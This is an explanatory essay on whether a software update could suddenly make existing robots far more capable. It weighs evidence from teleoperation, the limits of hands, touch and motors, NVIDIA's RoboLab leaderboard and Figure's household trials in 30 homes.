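# Could a software update make robots suddenly far more capable? The evidence on capability jumps and physical deployment

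## What a software update can and cannot change in a robot

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy", meaning a machine that moves or positions itself or other things under the control of a program. The program can change much faster than the machine. A manufacturer can send new software over a network to every connected robot it has sold, sometimes overnight (an over-the-air update), whereas motors, hands and factory layouts change only when somebody builds, ships and installs something. If robot software suddenly became much better, the robots already at work might become far more useful before anyone had built a new one.

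The research note *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* summarises an argument by Davidson and Hadshar that if AI and robots could replace most skilled human labour, automated factories could build more factories and robots could assemble more robots. They call this the industrial explosion. How soon it could start depends partly on whether new hardware is needed first. The note lists as an open question whether progress in AI could bring sudden progress in robotics.

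### The parts of a robot

A robot's body consists of rigid links, the joints between them, the actuators (often electric motors) that drive the joints, and an end-effector. The end-effector is the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, a five-fingered hand or a welding gun. Cameras and touch pads sense the surroundings, and other sensors measure the robot's own joint angles and motion, which roboticists call proprioception. An onboard computer runs the software. A particular combination of joints, hands, sensors and computer is called an embodiment.

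The software usually comes in layers that run at different speeds. The lowest layer is a controller that turns target joint positions into motor forces and, on a legged robot, may also keep it balanced. The next layer is the policy, a program that turns sensor readings into movements and is now usually a trained neural network. The top layer is a task planner, which breaks a request such as "clear the table" into steps and passes them to the policy.

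Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a humanoid maker's account of its own system, describes all three layers in one robot. The slow planner interprets the scene and the request. The policy sets targets for every joint 200 times a second. The controller, a small network trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion, handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Academic systems have similar layers but run at lower rates. In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026), which used a Unitree Go2, a language model ran about once a second, a planner ten times, the policy 50 times and the joint controller 200 times.

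*What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) writes the split between planner and policy as two formulas. The planner, π(l | o, I), picks the next instruction l based on the observation o (camera images, say) and the overall task I. The policy, π(a | o, l), picks the actions a based on the observation and that instruction. Each instruction stays in force for many steps of the policy because running the planner takes a lot of computation.

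A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. VLAs belong to a wider class, robot foundation models, which developers train on broad data from many tasks, and often many robots, before adapting them to particular work. According to the survey *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026), a VLA may also use the history of the interaction, and may output a short run of future actions instead of one. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as a VLA only if it generates control commands directly, which excludes programs that only pick from a list of ready-made skills. This distinction matters for updates because improving a program that picks from a fixed list doesn't give the robot any skills outside that list.

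The control interface, the level at which software commands a robot, strongly affects how well a model performs. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected general-purpose language models to robots at several levels, from raw motor forces up to simple steering instructions for a pretrained policy, and found that the same model could look weak at one level and strong at another. The models were too slow to command the legged robots directly in real time, which would take about 83 decisions a second. They managed 0.2 to 0.4, so the researchers paused the simulation between decisions. Putting a more capable language model on top of a robot therefore improves the planner but does not change the underlying policy.

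### What an update replaces

An update can replace any or all of a robot's controller, policy and planner. The body, sensors and computer stay the same, though new software can make better use of them.

Figure's robots show both what a software update can change and what it can't. The company's controller used to take in only the state of the robot's own body, so stairs and ramps required hand-tuned modes and an operator. Figure then trained a version that also uses images from the head cameras, which the robot already had, and reports that it climbs real stairs after training only in simulation. Helix 02 also picks single pills out of an organiser and pushes a measured dose from a syringe, but this work relies on palm cameras and on fingertip sensors that register a force of three grams. Those came with a new model of robot, the Figure 03. Figure says it redesigned that robot's sensors and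 hands specifically to suit its vision-language-action model, which suggests that new software alone would not have been enough.

These are a company's statements about its own product, so they warrant some skepticism. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure gave no error rates for its main demonstration of Helix 02 and did not say how many attempts the footage took. Stairs in general are not a solved problem either. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (2026), the reporter asked researchers at Boston Dynamics and Agility, two leading humanoid makers, whether their robots could handle any set of stairs or doorway. One answered "Not reliably", and the other did not think the problem was totally solved.

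The onboard computer sets a softer limit. Kawaharazuka and colleagues list delay and memory use on the robot among the obstacles to running VLAs, so a better policy may be too big for the robot's computer. Engineers can move some of the computation to another machine. In *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026), the policy ran on the robot's own computer while a separate workstation sent it reference motions over Wi-Fi. Moving computation off the robot probably helps most with the slow layers, since a robot that loses its connection mid-stride still has to stay upright.

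An update written for one make of robot may also not work on another. Robot bodies differ in their joints and sensors, so the commands that move one don't work on another, and Kawaharazuka and colleagues call transferring policies between them a major challenge. *LAP* (2026) claims to have partly solved this with a VLA that works to a substantial degree on robot bodies absent from its training data, the first to do so as far as its developers know. If results like that hold up, one piece of software might improve many makes of robot. Otherwise, each make would need a separate update, and the companies supplying those updates have very different software.

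### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous machines

Most industrial robots in use today have no learned policy. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) report that the large majority follow scripted or teleoperated routines. Their example of a scripted robot is an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An engineer writes the movements in advance, and the arm repeats them.

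Owners have always been able to reprogram industrial robot arms, and ISO includes "reprogrammable" in its definition of an industrial robot. But an arm may have a welding gun instead of a hand, no camera, and a position on the line where only car frames arrive. Even a much better control policy would add very little to what the arm could do there. The International Federation of Robotics' *Position paper on AI in robotics* describes other uses of AI, including recognising objects, inspecting products and navigating warehouses, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) is still emerging in industrial settings.

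In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely in real time. ISO classifies a teleoperated manipulator as a "robotic device" rather than a full robot. Because the person does the planner's work and much of the policy's, teleoperation is a rough test of the robot's body alone. The test can understate what the body can do, because controlling it remotely is difficult. A robotics company's chief executive writes in The Robot Report that operators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect.

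An autonomous robot perceives its surroundings, decides and acts without human control. In practice, some robots are only partly autonomous. Rivière and Denain describe cleaning robots from Loki Robotics that, by the company's account, have worked eight-hour shifts for over six months, with people taking over by teleoperation in many unusual cases. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows warehouse items, needs human intervention in the rare cases it cannot handle. An autonomous robot may also have a narrow range of skills. It might fold one kind of towel all day without help but be unable to fold a shirt. Success with objects, places or tasks that the policy was not trained on is called transfer. Rivière and Denain consider the lack of transfer the main bottleneck, since most demonstrations show a robot tuned to one task in one setting.

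### From capability to output

How much work a fleet of robots does is a product of five things:

output = machines × hours × task share × speed × success rate

Hours are how long each robot is available per day. Task share is the fraction of those hours for which there is work the robot can do. Speed is how fast the robot works relative to a person doing the same job, and the success rate is the fraction of its work that the robot does correctly without help. The result is measured in human-hours of useful work per day.

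The following table uses invented figures to illustrate the calculation when an update raises task share fivefold and speed fourfold.

| Invented example | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hours per day | 10 | 10 |
| Task share | 10% | 50% |
| Speed (person = 1) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Output (human-hours per day) | 1,800 | 36,000 |

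Output rises twentyfold with no new machines. The fleet goes from doing the work of 225 people on eight-hour days to doing the work of 4,500. To get the same increase with the old software, the owner would need 200,000 robots, which would take more than four years even if the fleet doubled every year. An update this large would matter a great deal, but it would be hard to repeat. Task share and success cannot go above 100%, so in the example, improving both could raise output only about 2.2 times further. Speed can also rise somewhat, until the motors or the material limit it. After that, growth has to come from more hours or more machines.

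Real values for these terms vary widely. Rivière and Denain say robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, and argue that working 20 hours a day makes up for it. By their own numbers, it does so only partly. Twenty hours is 2.5 times a person's eight-hour day, so a robot three times slower than a person does a little less work in a day, and one ten times slower does a quarter as much. Batteries can cut a robot's hours much further, since the best four-legged robots run for about two hours on a charge.

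The survey also describes a robot from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, at roughly 60% of human speed and with 99.4% success. Taken at face value, that is about 14 human-hours of work a day from one machine, on a single task. (It is also only one napkin every 100 seconds or so, which would mean a person needs a full minute for each. Unless the fold is elaborate, the speed figure looks generous.)

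Raising the success rate can matter more than the formula suggests, because the formula leaves out the consequences of failure. If a task takes one minute, a robot with a 90% success rate fails every ten minutes on average, and somebody has to stand nearby. At 99.9%, it fails about once in 17 hours. That is an 11% gain in the formula, but it may determine whether the robot is worth having on the site at all. Rivière and Denain found reliability above 99% in warehouse picking, and an average of around 52% in a set of difficult household-style tasks by the company Physical Intelligence.

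### Three separate claims

Discussions of a robotics "jump" tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that better software would greatly improve existing robots. In the formula, task share, speed and success would rise a lot while the hardware stayed the same. This claim is about how much unused ability the machines have, and it could be true even if the software took thirty years to arrive.

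The improvement could also come suddenly, and companies already advertise something similar. 1X (2026) announced an update for its home humanoid NEO which, according to the press release, lets the robot turn any request into a new ability, even with objects and places it has never encountered. This is a very large claim, and it comes from the vendor. Evidence about training gives reasons to expect either gradual or sudden progress. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites a finding by Epoch AI that the largest models for robotic manipulation use roughly 1% of the computing power that goes into frontier models in other fields, and concludes that data appears to be the constraint. Data from real robots accumulates gradually, which suggests gradual progress. But if simulation or video could replace that data, developers could train with far more computing power than they use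 now, and capabilities could jump.

Even if an update made a robot fully capable overnight, output might not rise quickly, because the robot would still need a customer with suitable work, approval to operate near people, and a record of not breaking things. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American points out that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. Humanoids are supposed to shorten this stage. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose company builds wheeled warehouse robots, attributes the hype about them to the idea that they could do existing jobs without anyone changing how the work is done. If the fleet is small to begin with, even a twentyfold gain adds little to a national economy.

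Views differ on what is holding robots back. Developers such as Figure and 1X think the main thing missing is control, and that a better policy would let robots do more with the bodies they already have. Others point to hands, touch and data. Kawaharazuka and colleagues stress that good demonstrations are expensive to collect and hard to scale. A third view is that manufacturing and integration (fitting a robot into a site) limit the pace of deployment, however good the software is. Thomas Black, in a Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), describes automated systems that are difficult to set up and program, often need custom-made parts, and support a whole trade of specialist installers.

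## What people can do through existing robot bodies

If people can already do useful work by teleoperating today's robots, the bodies have abilities that their software doesn't use. The argument goes like this:

1. A person who has never used a particular remote-controlled machine can learn to work it within hours.
2. An AI that controls machines at least as well as a person could learn it too.
3. The machine responds to a command in the same way whoever, or whatever, sends it.
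4. So whatever a skilled operator achieves through a robot is a minimum for what new software could achieve through the same robot.

People get good at driving an arbitrary robot after "hours not years of practice", a reader writes in a comment under Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots*, an essay that predicts robotics will lag behind the rest of AI. If AI could not clearly beat people at this, the commenter argues, there would hardly have been an intelligence explosion (a runaway rise in what AI can do). On this view, AI would drive the robots itself, without first having to do years of robotics research.

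Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues from history in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that hardware is not the bottleneck. Operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through machines. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think. Binder expects any AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate robots too, since remote jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning. *The AI industrial explosion part 5*, a longer essay that makes the same case, estimates that a person can learn to operate most machines passably within a few hours and proficiently within months.

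Binder also compares robot hands with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. Amputees farm and weld with these hooks, and he considers current robot hands better. The comparison makes robots look slightly more capable than they are, because a person using a hook can still feel weight and resistance through the arm muscles. Still, it shows how much skilled work a person can do without natural fingers.

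The least settled step is whether an AI can control a robot as well as a person can. *Robot-Use Agents* (Isola, 2026) describes a general-purpose language model controlling a robot. The model runs in a data centre, so the robot needs no new sensors, motors or processor, only a connection through which the model can read the sensors and send commands. Isola, an AI researcher at MIT, adds that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than robots with dedicated software, and that the model's thinking time and internet delays slow every command. He suspects that developers will overcome these problems, and the argument requires only that some future software does.

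The historical examples show that a well-controlled machine can do skilled work, but nuclear manipulators, submersibles and surgical robots are specialised, and a software update would have to work on the robots already in factories and warehouses. Binder himself notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so the owners of these machines put up with slow and expensive work. Subsea builders also make the operator's job easier by using connectors designed for machines to join.

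An operator's failure is also harder to interpret than a success, because the cause may be the camera view, the delay or the hand controls rather than the robot's body.

### Current arms and humanoids under human control

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a company event, apparently with people controlling them remotely. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* (2026), the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software was not. Remote operators have done more varied work with 1X's NEO. In a Wall Street Journal test, an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset used it to fold laundry, load a dishwasher and get a bottle out of the fridge. Another operator used an earlier version to make a steak dinner.

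Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain running it, and that people who blame the hardware are making excuses. Tedrake works on learned control, so he may be inclined to see control as the missing part. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* gives a more guarded assessment that humanoids can physically do a wide range of light domestic tasks, though slowly and clumsily. The demonstrations include nothing heavy or forceful, such as digging or using power tools.

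Researchers' recordings of teleoperated arms, made to train policies, have a similar gap. They cover a broad range of light household and tabletop work, mostly with grippers much simpler than a human hand, but contain few examples of tool use. This could reflect the limits of the robot bodies or what researchers chose to record, and the essay does not establish which.

Videos of this kind show that a task is possible, but not how often the operator failed or how long a person would have taken by hand. One set of training data gives a rough idea of speed. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, the company Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples of people driving the robot through the task, or about eight hours of data. That is roughly two minutes and 45 seconds per sock, while most people could do it by hand in a few seconds. Some of the eight hours may have been pauses, so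 the true figure could be lower, but the operators were probably still many times slower than they would have been by hand.

This slowness might explain why so few companies employ remote workers to drive robots, a scarcity that would otherwise count against the claim that the bodies are good enough. Suppose an operator earns $5 an hour and takes five times as long as a person on site. Wages alone then come to $25 for work that person would do in an hour, close to the $30 an hour that Binder uses as the cost of a human worker, and the owner still has to pay for the robot. If the operator took only twice as long, wages would come to $10 and the business would look attractive. The scarcity of such businesses is therefore some evidence that operators are slow, or fail often, at much of the work that companies would pay for, though it doesn't show that the work is impossible.

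### What the operator lacks

Benjie Holson, who spent eight years at Google's Everyday Robots project, has listed what goes missing when a person drives a robot to produce training data. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, quotes the list with approval:

- There is no good standard way to let the operator feel forces at the robot's wrists.
- The operator can't do much with the robot's fingers beyond opening and closing the hand.
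- The operator has no sense of touch.
- Precision, which Holson guessed from videos, is about 1 to 3 centimetres.

He points out that folding towels suits these conditions because it needs little force and only a simple pinch, and the operator can see how good the grip is. Delay makes the operator's work harder, because they see the result of each movement late and have to move in small steps and wait.

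Better software would remove some of these handicaps, so in these respects the operator's result understates what the body could do. A policy running on the robot does not have to wait for video to cross the internet, and it can command every finger joint at once, which a person with a hand controller can't. The imprecision also seems to come largely from how people control the robots, since industrial arms place tools far more accurately.

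Touch is different because it depends on whether the robot has touch sensors. If it does, software could use signals that an operator never receives. Without them, software gets no more touch information than the operator does, and no update can change that. For example, the Figure 03's new fingertip sensors do nothing for the robots that Figure built before it.

### Hands and touch

Inference Magazine, drawing on an article in Construction Physics, compares robot hands with human ones. An average man can lift 20 kg or more in each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kg, and the Shadow hand, which its maker advertises as the most advanced five-fingered robotic hand in the world, can carry 4 kg. The gap in touch sensing is much wider, at more than a hundredfold, which is hard to dismiss even though counting sensors is a crude measure. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors,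 while one robot hand has 17 tactile sensors and a Unitree model has 94.

The hands used in industry are simpler still. The most common type remains two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s, and suction cups are used for much of the other work. Brooks reports that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industrial use. He knows the problem well because his companies have built and sold robots for decades, but his current company competes with the humanoid makers he criticises.

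Brooks supports his main argument, which is about how robots learn, partly with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a loose match from the table, and takes four times as long. Brooks infers that dexterity depends on touch.

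He also argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw signal into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for instance, split sound into frequency bands with methods that grew out of telephone engineering. People have no comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. Yet companies such as Figure and Tesla say they are training humanoids mainly on video of people's hands, which leaves out touch. Brooks concludes that these robots will not learn dexterity, and that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

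The match experiment also supports the other side, because the woman did light the match, though more slowly, with numb fingertips. She still had feeling in the rest of her hand and in her muscles, which most robots lack. *The AI industrial explosion part 5* mentions other people with numbed fingertips who grip too hard and fumble fast movements, but can hold a brimming glass without spilling it. Some people with permanent numbness learn to guide their hands by sight. Taking four times as long may be acceptable for a robot that can work through the night, but it would matter much more on an assembly line where every station has to keep pace.

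Brooks's argument about data rules out a sudden gain mainly for robots without good touch sensors and for companies that don't record touch. If a robot has good touch sensors, researchers could collect the missing data, train a better policy and install it as a software update. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT has tried one way of collecting this data. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside their own, and their fingers drive the robot's fingers and feel some of the resistance at the robot's joints. It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* rejects Brooks's overall conclusion but agrees that he raises important points.

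### Motors, force and heat

Most learned policies set target positions for the robot's joints but don't control the force the joints apply. This works until the robot touches something, because robot limbs are stiff and heavy compared with human ones. A small error in position can then produce a large force, and as Agrawal told Quanta Magazine, "bad things are going to happen" to delicate objects.

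The usual workaround is to move slowly. Agrawal compares it to pushing a chair with a car, which a careful driver can do precisely at low speed. This is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves smoothly when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it handles car parts. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left Boston Dynamics, thinks that many useful tasks don't strictly need force control, but that no useful autonomous humanoid will be able to rely on position control alone.

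An update could help with this on some robots. Many newer legged robots use quasi-direct-drive motors, in which the electric current is closely proportional to the force, so the motor can serve as a rough force sensor. These robots may therefore already have force information that their policies don't use. Agrawal's group is working on the software side by training humanoids in simulation to yield when they meet resistance. Robots with stiffer, heavily geared joints would probably need extra sensors first.

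The motors have weaknesses too. Inference Magazine lists low turning force for their weight, slow reactions, high inertia and poor performance at small sizes, which is a particular problem for fingers. ARIA, a British research funding agency, is paying for work on possible alternatives, including artificial muscles that contract under a voltage and magnet arrangements that could replace gearboxes. Most of Quanta's experts thought robots needed new hardware, such as touch sensors and hands that combine strength with low inertia, as well as new software, but none thought artificial muscles were necessary.

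Heat already limits how long some humanoids can work. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid copies an operator's whole-body posture. It worked well, but the motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use, especially when the robot crouched. If the robot ran for too long, it shut down and collapsed. Human control didn't help because the limit came from the motors.

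The Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids, has the same problem. Understanding AI cites an analyst's estimate that a G1 from a year or two ago could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it had to rest for 30 to 60. Since Unitree improved the design, operators get 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. In the output formula, the share of time the robot can work rose from roughly 8–14% to 33–60%. This gain of about fourfold in hours came from new hardware. The G1 is built with cheap parts, so better humanoids may perform much better.

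Batteries also limit working hours. The best four-legged robots run for two hours on a charge, a quarter of a normal shift, and a humanoid uses energy just to stay upright. Owners can swap batteries or rotate robots, so this limit mostly raises the cost of a job rather than ruling it out. It doesn't affect an arm bolted to the floor, which can run on mains power.

Inference Magazine argues that even very capable AI would still need physical trials to improve robot hardware. It might design a good layout for a touch sensor, but simulation is a poor substitute for testing how the material holds up under a month of heavy use. AI would reduce the number of rounds of building and testing without eliminating them. For example, Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, had some robots that worked in the field for a while and then began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in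 the leg had flexed over thousands of steps, until crouching disconnected a cable and standing up reconnected it. A simulation would have found this only if someone had thought to model the flexing board.

### The humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, Holson published the Humanoid Olympics, a list of 15 manipulation tasks that he judged to be beyond current robots. The tasks included opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich from a closed jar, turning a sock inside out and peeling an orange. Most of the 15 would be trivial for an eight-year-old. In the same post, he listed the lack of force feedback and touch among the weaknesses of current training methods, so the tasks were a fair test of how much those gaps matter.

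Three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done 10 of the 15 using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The result surprised Holson, who told Scientific American that it was "wild". Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, has also said that her team was surprised by how far policies can get without any sensing beyond cameras.

However, the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts, and on almost all the tasks they took 4 to 10 times as long as a person. They also needed separate practice for each task, such as peeling an orange. The company's researchers drove a robot through the task many times, then adapted the model to it.

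The 52% measures the policy's performance. People had to complete each task through the robot before the policy could learn it, so the robot bodies were good enough for those ten tasks, at least some of the time. Part of the slowness probably comes from the operators, since a policy that imitates slow demonstrations tends to be slow. Better software could therefore improve both figures without new hardware. In one event, however, the robot's gripper was too wide for the task, which training could not fix.

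In January 2026, Holson set a harder list of tasks, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them. This does not settle whether the obstacle is bodies or software, because the tasks are demanding for both. Hammering requires force and a firm grip, while catching an egg requires moving quickly and yielding on contact. Two other tasks, taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, are on the list because they have many steps, which is mostly a problem for the planning software.

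### What the bodies allow and what they rule out

Existing robot bodies can plausibly do most light handling of objects they can see and reach, as long as the work can go slowly. This includes picking and packing goods, folding clothes, loading dishwashers, and opening many doors. Human operators or learned policies have already done all of these tasks with current hardware, but reliability, speed, and transfer to new situations are still lacking. With better software, factory arms that already have suitable grippers and cameras could take on more varied work and recover from mistakes that now require a person to fix.

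Heavier work is mostly beyond today's humanoids. Their hands are too weak for many loads that people carry, and small robots like the G1 overheat when holding a box of a couple of kilograms. Industrial arms are strong enough, and some can lift 2,300 kg, but they stay in one place and can use only the tools fitted to them. Building a robot with that kind of strength that can move around a building site is probably ordinary engineering, as *The AI industrial explosion part 5* argues, but it would still require new machines.

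Work that people do by feel looks hardest for robots. A mechanic can reconnect a plug behind a panel without seeing it, but most grippers have almost no sense of touch. Routing cables is also difficult because they bend unpredictably. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness. Better prediction of how cables move might help with that, but reconnecting a hidden plug would also require fingertips with a better sense of touch.

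The essay gives a rough guess that only a few percent of the tasks needed for industrial production would be impossible to automate. That estimate is for an economy devoted to heavy industry, in which about a third of the work needs movement and manual dexterity and most of the rest needs no body at all. It also assumes new machines, tools mounted directly on robot arms, and factories redesigned so that robots never have to reach behind a panel. An overnight software update would provide none of these, so the share of manual work that existing robots can't do must be considerably larger than a few percent.

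## Experiments that change the software and keep the robot

A more direct test of what an update could do is to have a robot repeat the same tasks with only its policy changed. Its body and cameras stay the same, so any large difference in the results should come from the software.

NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 leaderboard compares policies that control the same simulated arm. On 13 November 2026, it listed 21 of them. π0, a VLA that Physical Intelligence released in 2024, succeeded in 5.0% of its trials. Its 2025 successor, π0.5, succeeded in 28.0%, and the leading entry, AMP1, in 86.0%. At face value, replacing π0 with AMP1 would make an unchanged arm succeed about 17 times as often.

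### One simulated arm, 21 policies

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) has 120 tasks for a simulated Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. All the tasks involve picking up objects on a table and putting them somewhere. The robot might have to put an onion in a wooden bowl, turn mugs the right way up, or stack four blocks in a given order of colours. One camera views the table from outside and another sits on the wrist. The average task has two steps and nine objects in view. Each task's difficulty rating is its number of steps plus a score for the hardest skill involved, from 0 for recognising an object to 3 for turning one over.

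Many older benchmarks let developers train and test a policy in nearly identical simulated scenes, so a policy could score highly by memorising them. Yang and colleagues instead tested policies trained on DROID, a public collection of recordings from real arms of this type. Those policies had been trained on plenty of data from the arm but none from the 120 tasks. The objects were only partly new, since about 69% of the object words in the tasks also appear in DROID.

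The table shows six of the 21 entries. Speed is the average speed of the gripper.

| Policy | Kind | Trials | Success, all tasks | Simple tasks | Complex tasks | Speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | VLA | 1,200 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 4.2 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 1,200 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 13.5% | 5.4 |
| Cosmic | Planner with learned models | 1,200 | 42.3% | 46.6% | 31.8% | 7.9 |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 1,200 | 49.2% | 51.6% | 32.4% | 5.4 |
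| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 1,200 | 57.1% | 59.4% | 50.6% | 5.5 |
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 3,000 | 86.0% | 86.8% | 79.1% | 8.1 |

The cleanest comparison is between π0 and π0.5. Both policies come from the same company, take the same inputs and have 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so a computer that can run one can presumably run the other. The success rate of π0.5 was 5.6 times that of π0. π0.5 also handled a wider range of tasks, as π0 failed all 170 of its attempts at complex tasks and π0.5 completed 23.

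But π0.5 still failed in nearly three quarters of its trials, and its performance depended a lot on the wording of the instruction. When Yang and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 15.3%. In one scene, it took 8.9 seconds to follow "Take all the bananas out of the bin" and 20.1 seconds to follow "Take the bananas out", and it never finished when told to "Empty the grey bin".

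### What AMP1's score means

AMP1 is a different kind of program, which NVIDIA classes as an "agentic LM". That probably means a language model that works out what to do and directs other software to move the arm. NVIDIA's table does not list AMP1's developer, its language model or the model's size, so it is hard to tell whether AMP1 could run on a robot's own computer, or how much of the result comes from the language model rather than the software around it. The 120 tasks are also public, and the table does not show whether AMP1's developer practised on them.

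Its lead over π0.5 is largest on complex tasks, where it succeeds almost six times as often and where a better planner would help most. It also succeeds about three times as often on simple tasks, many of which are a single pick-and-place, so it must be better at handling objects too.

AMP1 may also get more information from its cameras. NVIDIA marks its inputs "RGBDP" and those of π0.5 "RGBP". The D almost certainly stands for depth images, which record how far away each point in the scene is. Three other entries with the same code as AMP1 scored 28.2%, 34.4% and 42.3%, so depth alone doesn't explain AMP1's 86%. Using depth might not require new hardware, because the real DROID arms carry stereo cameras, which can calculate depth from two lenses. However, real depth images tend to be noisier than simulated ones, especially around shiny or transparent objects.

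The best of those three other entries is Cosmic, which has about 350 million parameters. It combines learned models with task and motion planning, an older method in which a program searches for a sequence of movements that reaches the goal without collisions. Cosmic beats π0.5 with about a tenth of the parameters and a similar amount of memory, so a large gain over π0.5 doesn't require bigger onboard computers.

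In the output formula, going from π0.5 to AMP1 multiplies the success rate by about 3.1 and the gripper's speed by 1.5. Together, these would give 4.6 times as much work per hour if AMP1 needed no extra computing time. That is a large assumption, because Berman, Ilie and colleagues had to pause their simulation while language models selected actions, and a real robot's surroundings can't be paused. NVIDIA reports how fast the gripper moves but not how many minutes each task takes, so the true gain could be much smaller.

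Most entries attempted each task 10 times, while AMP1 attempted each 25 times. The extra trials make AMP1's average more precise but don't raise it. The 95% margin of error is about one percentage point either way for AMP1's score and two and a half for π0.5's. Scores for individual tasks are far less certain. Yang and colleagues put the error at about 30 points either way when a policy succeeds in around half of 10 trials.

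### Do the simulated results hold for real arms?

NVIDIA states on its leaderboard that policies rank in the same order in RoboLab as in the real world. The evidence comes from RoboArena, where volunteers run pairs of policies on real robot arms and the results feed into Elo ratings, as in chess. Only four policies had scores in both RoboLab and RoboArena: π0.5, π0, a variant called π0-FAST, and a simpler policy built on the PaliGemma model.

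The two rankings matched exactly, which would happen by luck one time in 24 with four policies. The scores had a correlation of 0.68, but four pairs of unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly about a third of the time. None of the four policies is a language-model agent and none uses depth images, so the match is hardly evidence about AMP1. Matching ranks also wouldn't show that a score of 86% in simulation would stay the same on a real table.

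The leaderboard doesn't show whether NVIDIA or the developer ran AMP1's 3,000 trials. In *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, a roboticist who once ran a similar competition calls RoboLab's approach "in many ways the gold standard", because NVIDIA's staff ran every test and nobody could submit their own results. RoboArena had trouble with teams that volunteered to judge policies and then left many of their assigned evaluations unfinished. By November, however, RoboLab had a submission process, which NVIDIA had paused to revise.

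The tasks also leave out some of the work that is hardest for existing robot hands. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RoboLab has no cloth, cables or bags and few tasks that require careful control of force.

The same researchers also tested π0.5 on two easy tasks after moving one of its cameras. It succeeded in 85% of trials when they moved the outside camera, but only 60% when they moved the one on the wrist. Robots that have been in use for a while may have slightly misaligned cameras, in which case some robots in a fleet would gain less from an update than the developer's tests suggest.

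When the RoboLab paper came out in April 2026, π0.5 had the best score. Seven months later, 14 entries on the leaderboard were ahead of it and the best score had tripled. Whatever AMP1's exact result, π0.5 was clearly not close to the limit of what software could do with this simulated arm.

### Housework in 30 unfamiliar homes

The strongest evidence from real robots comes from Figure, which announced Helix 2.5 on 17 September 2026. Its humanoids did three household jobs in 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The next table combines the rules of the test with the counts from Figure's chart. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports the rules, and Park's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement, reproduces the chart.

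| Job | What the robot had to do | Time limit | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | Put all 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make a bed | Put the pillows and duvet corners at the top of the bed and smooth the duvet | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
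| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the total without pretraining, but its own counts come to 8.3%.)

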